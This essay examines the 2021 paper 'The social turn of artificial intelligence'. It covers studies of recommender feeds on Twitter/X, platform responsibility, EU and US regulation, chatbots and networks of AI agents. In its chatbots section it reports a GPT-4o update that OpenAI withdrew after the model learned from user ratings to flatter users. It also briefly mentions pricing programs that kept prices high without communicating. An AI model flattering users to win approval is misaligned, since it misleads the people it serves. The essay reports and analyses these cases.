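The claim that platforms and users have different goals is easier to test. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

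Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Milli and colleagues also found that the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, the algorithm served the company's goal but went somewhat against what users said they wanted. There was no such conflict for tweets in general.

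Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by what each user had asked for. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. A feed can therefore match its users' wishes better and still be bad for political debate. Korinek and Balwit's distinction describes this gap between what users want and what is good for society. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and participants may have given answers that made them look good.

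*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of the same platform, now called X. It surveyed 715 users on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with their feeds. X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) attributes this to the way X measures interest. People are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm gives particular weight to replies, so it treats an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more such posts.

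Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model scores each post for values such as caring and tolerance, and the feed ranks posts by these scores, using the weight the user gives each value. As Epstein acknowledges, such a feed might only reflect people's existing tastes.

All these studies treat users' wishes as separate from the platform, but the platform can change them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment was completed by 4,965 users. For those who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations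 in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them afterwards. This weakens the comparison in the Twitter audit, since an algorithm may have influenced which accounts filled the chronological feed. It also makes value alignment harder to define, because a platform that helps to form its users' preferences could match those preferences better by changing them.

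*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested whether different rankings could do better. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder, add or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from reliable sources.

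On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. The effect was small and only just statistically significant in a study with ten main outcomes. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's algorithm was designed to maximise the time people spent there, outsiders using a browser extension did better.

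However, users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the feed that added news and with one that challenged political stereotypes. In another experiment, reported by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that demoted "super-posters" and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The interests of the company, its users and society partly overlap, and how much they do depends on the platform and the ranking.

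### Who is responsible

At the end of the paper, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman ask, without answering, who is responsible for a social machine's behaviour: the users, the designers, the participants or the system itself. The list is odd because it names users and participants separately, although the users of a recommender are participants by the paper's own definition, and because it leaves out the company that owns the platform.

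The paper's definition of autonomy does not give a platform's owner an excuse, though readers may object that it does. By this definition, an autonomous system only has to pick its own actions, and an employer can be responsible for employees who decide for themselves how to do their work. The suggestion that a company "cannot steer" its platform is more useful as an excuse, since people do not usually blame someone for what they could not prevent. But a company can decide not to run a system it cannot control, and the paper raises the question of whether it is reasonable to let such an agent operate.

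The cases of YouTube and Facebook suggest that the companies control their platforms' goals. They chose the targets, had the data to see the effects, and could change the targets again. An individual viewer has no comparable power and may not know that a click affects what other people see. Choosing a target is also a decision about whose interests count. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes this point about any system that maximises an unweighted average, since equal weights are themselves a choice about how to distribute benefits.

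A company is still more to blame for some of its platform's effects than for others. Facebook might reasonably say that it did not foresee how Polish parties would react in 2018, but it could not say so after its own staff reported the reaction. When operators break existing norms, Korinek and Balwit recommend enforcing those norms on developers and operators. For new harms that existing norms do not cover, they say society needs new norms, including some that apply directly to AI systems. The operator can remain responsible under such norms, because only the company can change a recommender that breaks a rule about what it may promote.

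## Reception and the authors' later views, 2021 to 2026

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* has had a modest response. Crossref counted 20 works citing it in April 2026. In June the University of Trieste's record for the paper showed 20 citations in Scopus and 18 in Web of Science, and these counts largely overlap. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's earlier paper on scoring a whole society, *On social machines for algorithmic regulation* (2019), has 38 citations in Scopus, though it came out two years earlier. There seems to be no sustained published reply to the 2021 argument.

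Philosophers in particular have rarely cited "The social turn of artificial intelligence". PhilArchive, their field's main archive, had recorded 636 downloads of the paper but lists only one work that cites it. The archive lists five that cite the 2019 paper, but one of these is "The social turn" itself, and Scantamburlo co-wrote another.

The other three use the earlier paper for different purposes. In *Political machines*, Papakyriakopoulos (2022) claims that social machines are always political and offers a five-point framework for classifying how influence works in them. This is relevant to the question of whose goals a platform pursues. The Polish parties that rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's formula were exerting this kind of influence, which would be easy to overlook if one considered only the platform's emergent goal. Burgess (2022) is less worried about government by algorithm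 than Cristianini and Scantamburlo were. He uses four hypothetical cases to argue that even extreme technological change need not leave democracy or the rule of law worse off.

Andrada, Clowes and Smart (2023) distinguish two meanings of "transparency". People see *through* a tool when they use it without noticing it, and they see *into* it when they can tell how it works. Viewers can see through a video feed without seeing into it, which may help explain how they become participants without knowing it.

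### One machine or many

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, also assume that people and machines form a single social system. But they emphasise the "multiplicity, independence, and heterogeneity" of the machines, whereas the 2021 paper describes one machine. They cite Hendler, Berners-Lee and other web researchers for the idea of a social machine, rather than Cristianini. They exclude recommender systems, which they treat as background infrastructure, so the two papers make few competing claims about video sites.

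Cristianini and his co-authors and Tsvetkova and colleagues give competing accounts of auctions. Cristianini and his co-authors present eBay as one machine that finds the highest bidder. Tsvetkova and colleagues review studies of auctions in which some bidders use sniping programs, which bid at the last moment. These programs gain their owners little or nothing, but newcomers who lose to one become less likely to bid again. Describing the whole site as a single agent hides the fact that a sniping program works for the bidder who owns it.

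A more serious example is pricing programs that learn by trial and error. In simulations, they kept prices high without communicating with one another, and studies of petrol stations and online shops suggest a similar effect. Under the 2021 definitions, one could call such a market a single agent whose goal is high prices, but a competition authority would still have to work out which firms' programs to change.

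*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), which studies the feedback loop between users and recommenders, is closer to the main example in "The social turn of artificial intelligence". It describes a simulation in which police patrol the districts with the highest predicted crime each day. Officers find more crime where they patrol, the program learns from their reports, and its predictions drift away from the historical pattern. The researchers who built the simulation also proposed a fix, which makes further patrols to a district less likely as reports from it come in. So a feedback loop can produce results that nobody chose, and a fairly small change to the rules may be enough to correct them.

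Pedreschi and colleagues also discuss a theoretical model in which a recommender with perfect accuracy quickly narrowed its users' interests. Some randomness in the users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

They treat users and recommenders as separate parties that change each other, much as Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman did in 2018. One can evidently study the feedback without deciding whether the users are parts of an agent. The harder problem is a lack of data, since most studies record what people chose but not what the platform had shown them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their software. Without that information, it is hard to tell how much of a platform's direction comes from its users and how much from its software.

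### Cristianini's later books

Cristianini has published four books for general readers since 2023, and over the course of them his attention moves from platforms to language models.

In *The Shortcut* (2023), Cristianini still located the intelligence in the whole system. He opens its ninth chapter, "Social Machines", by suggesting that people searching for intelligence "may be looking in the wrong place", since the agents they meet every day could be social machines with billions of participants. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he called this "a new perspective" in which intelligent behaviour "might be the emergent property" of all those people interacting with an online system. This is more cautious than "The social turn of artificial intelligence" (2021), which argues outright that such agents exist. He also writes in the chapter that the result depends on "how we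 draw the boundaries of a system", which is close to the draft's defence of the idea as a useful way of describing things.

Cristianini drew the boundary differently in a January 2024 interview. When Anthony (2024), in *Meet the Academic*, asked whether people should worry about manipulation by AI, Cristianini replied that users are "part of the environment that certain learning agents need to 'exploit'". This is the 2018 model, which places the user outside the machine. His answer was not a retraction, and he may use whichever description suits the question, but it suggests that he regards the single-agent view as optional.

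He added that one should distinguish intended from secondary effects, which the 2021 definition of a goal does not do. He also told Anthony that he would once have named AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as the major recent development in AI, but now had to name large language models. He thought these models raised a new version of the control problem, because a model that breaks a task into steps chooses its own intermediate goals, and those might violate people's norms even if the original task does not.

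According to Heos.it's notice, Cristianini's *Machina sapiens* (2024) is about agents such as ChatGPT, which developers trained for some abilities and which acquired others while processing books and web pages. In *L'IA ha saputo conquistare il segreto della conoscenza*, Di Giacomo (2024) reports his view that people have lost nothing but are no longer the only ones who know the world. *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman") followed in 2025.

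The fourth book, *Forma mentis* (2026), looks for the thinking inside the model. Donghi's review, *Verso un'etologia dell'IA* (2026), retells one of its examples. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the language model Claude answers Austin. Researchers found a group of artificial neurons that represents Texas and becomes active as Claude works out the answer. When they suppressed this group and activated the one for California instead, Claude answered Sacramento, and when they activated the one for Georgia, it answered Atlanta.

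This is better evidence of an informed choice, in the 2021 paper's sense, than the paper had for YouTube, because the researchers changed the internal state and saw the answer change. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman could only infer what happened inside YouTube's software from a general description.

Cristianini keeps much of the older argument. In *Forma mentis*, as Donghi reports, he again attributes abilities to a whole rather than to its parts, writing that some abilities exist only in a large enough network and cannot be reduced to its individual connections. The parts are now artificial neurons instead of people. He still avoids claims about minds. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may attribute beliefs and desires to a system if this helps to predict its behaviour, and he recommends studying these models as ethologists study animals.

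Cristianini's co-authors focused more on policy in their later statements. Scantamburlo, with Francesca Foffano and Atia Cortés, examined how EU member states planned to use AI for the good of society. In an endorsement for Cristianini's *The Shortcut*, Ladyman wrote that AI could have taken a different form, and that "regulation and scrutiny" could make it more compatible with human flourishing.

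### Regulators and courts

The 2021 paper says that understanding social machines is essential for regulating them, but it proposes no rules. The European Union adopted some rules for them in 2022 in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024.

Article 27 of the act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks that arise from the design or functioning of their services, including recommenders, and take measures to reduce them. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

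These rules fit the paper's view of platforms in one respect. The risks they cover include actual and foreseeable effects on public debate, elections and mental health, and a regulator need not prove that anyone intended them. But the act puts the duties on the company and does not adopt the suggestion that nobody controls such systems.

The Commission applied this reasoning to TikTok in February 2026. It preliminarily found that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the act, and that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users. It suggested changing the service's basic design, including the recommender. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

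The option without profiling is a limited remedy. A feed that ranks videos by overall popularity would satisfy Article 38, but every viewer's clicks would still affect what the others see, so someone who chose that feed would still be a participant by the paper's definitions. The option is also of little use if the app keeps switching it off. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it.

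In liability cases, American courts have described recommenders in very different ways. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by recommending its content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, describing the algorithms as part of a general infrastructure that matched content with users regardless of what the content was or who the users were. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge from her feed. A federal appeals court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so the law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts did not block the claim. The court did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

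The judges in *Anderson* added that the case might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it. The paper draws roughly the same contrast, between Mechanical Turk and YouTube, to decide whether a machine is autonomous. The court used a similar contrast to decide whether a company could be held liable for what its software had selected, and greater autonomy in the software made the company more exposed to liability.

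### Chatbots

The 2021 paper does not discuss chatbots, but its definitions of an intelligent agent easily cover them. A chatbot selects one of many possible replies, and its reply affects what the user does next. It is autonomous because its selection depends on its internal state and the conversation so far. It remains autonomous even though the user sets the task, just as YouTube does even though a company chooses its target. A chatbot also achieves outcomes such as answering a question correctly far more often than it would by selecting replies at random.

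It is less clear whether a chatbot is a social machine. Developers train chatbots on text by millions of people, then pay other people to rate or compare the answers. The raters are participants in the paper's sense, since each does a small standardised task, much like a worker on Mechanical Turk. The writers' status is more doubtful. They could be participants without knowing it, but most wrote for other readers, often long before the machine existed, and they resemble the chess players whose recorded games were used to train a program.

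One test of whether a system is a social machine is to imagine that every human contributor stopped on the same day. A video site would soon be unable to predict who might like its newest videos, while a chatbot would answer questions about as well the next day and go out of date only gradually. By this test, the company's training operation is a social machine and the finished chatbot is not. But if the company uses people's conversations and ratings to train the next version, it has a feedback loop like YouTube's, except that each cycle takes weeks or months.

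Such a loop can produce the mismatch of goals that the paper describes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the updated model flattered users. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had rewarded the answers they liked at the time, and the system moved towards a result OpenAI had not intended. As with YouTube and Facebook, the company could still reverse the change once it noticed the effect.

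### Networks of AI agents

On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, AI agents are supposed to write the posts and comments while humans only watch. This makes it resemble a social machine without people, but the security company Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not check whether a post came from an AI.

The paper's definition of a social machine requires human parts that carry out specific subtasks. An owner who tells an agent what to post is such a part, but one who sets an agent running and forgets about it is more like the manufacturer of a part. Early Moltbook was therefore probably a social machine, mostly because people were doing things that the forum's description ruled out.

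A network made up entirely of AI agents would not be a social machine by the 2021 definitions, however socially it behaved. Simon (2026) argues in *The Crowd in the Machine* that groups of OpenAI's agents formed real social networks in two incidents that year, with their own norms and hierarchy. Such a group can still be an intelligent agent by the 2021 definitions, because these don't restrict what an agent is made of.

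Cristianini and his co-authors come close to this point when they discuss how easily machines could replace gig workers. Suppose someone likewise replaced the viewers of a video site, one at a time, with programs that clicked exactly as the viewers would have. The recommendations would stay the same, but the site would stop being a social machine once the last viewer was replaced.

The human parts therefore matter more to the paper's concern with value alignment than to its account of intelligence. In a network of AI agents, the paper's test of alignment would compare the agents' goals with the goal of the system they form, leaving out the agents' owners and everyone else the network affects.
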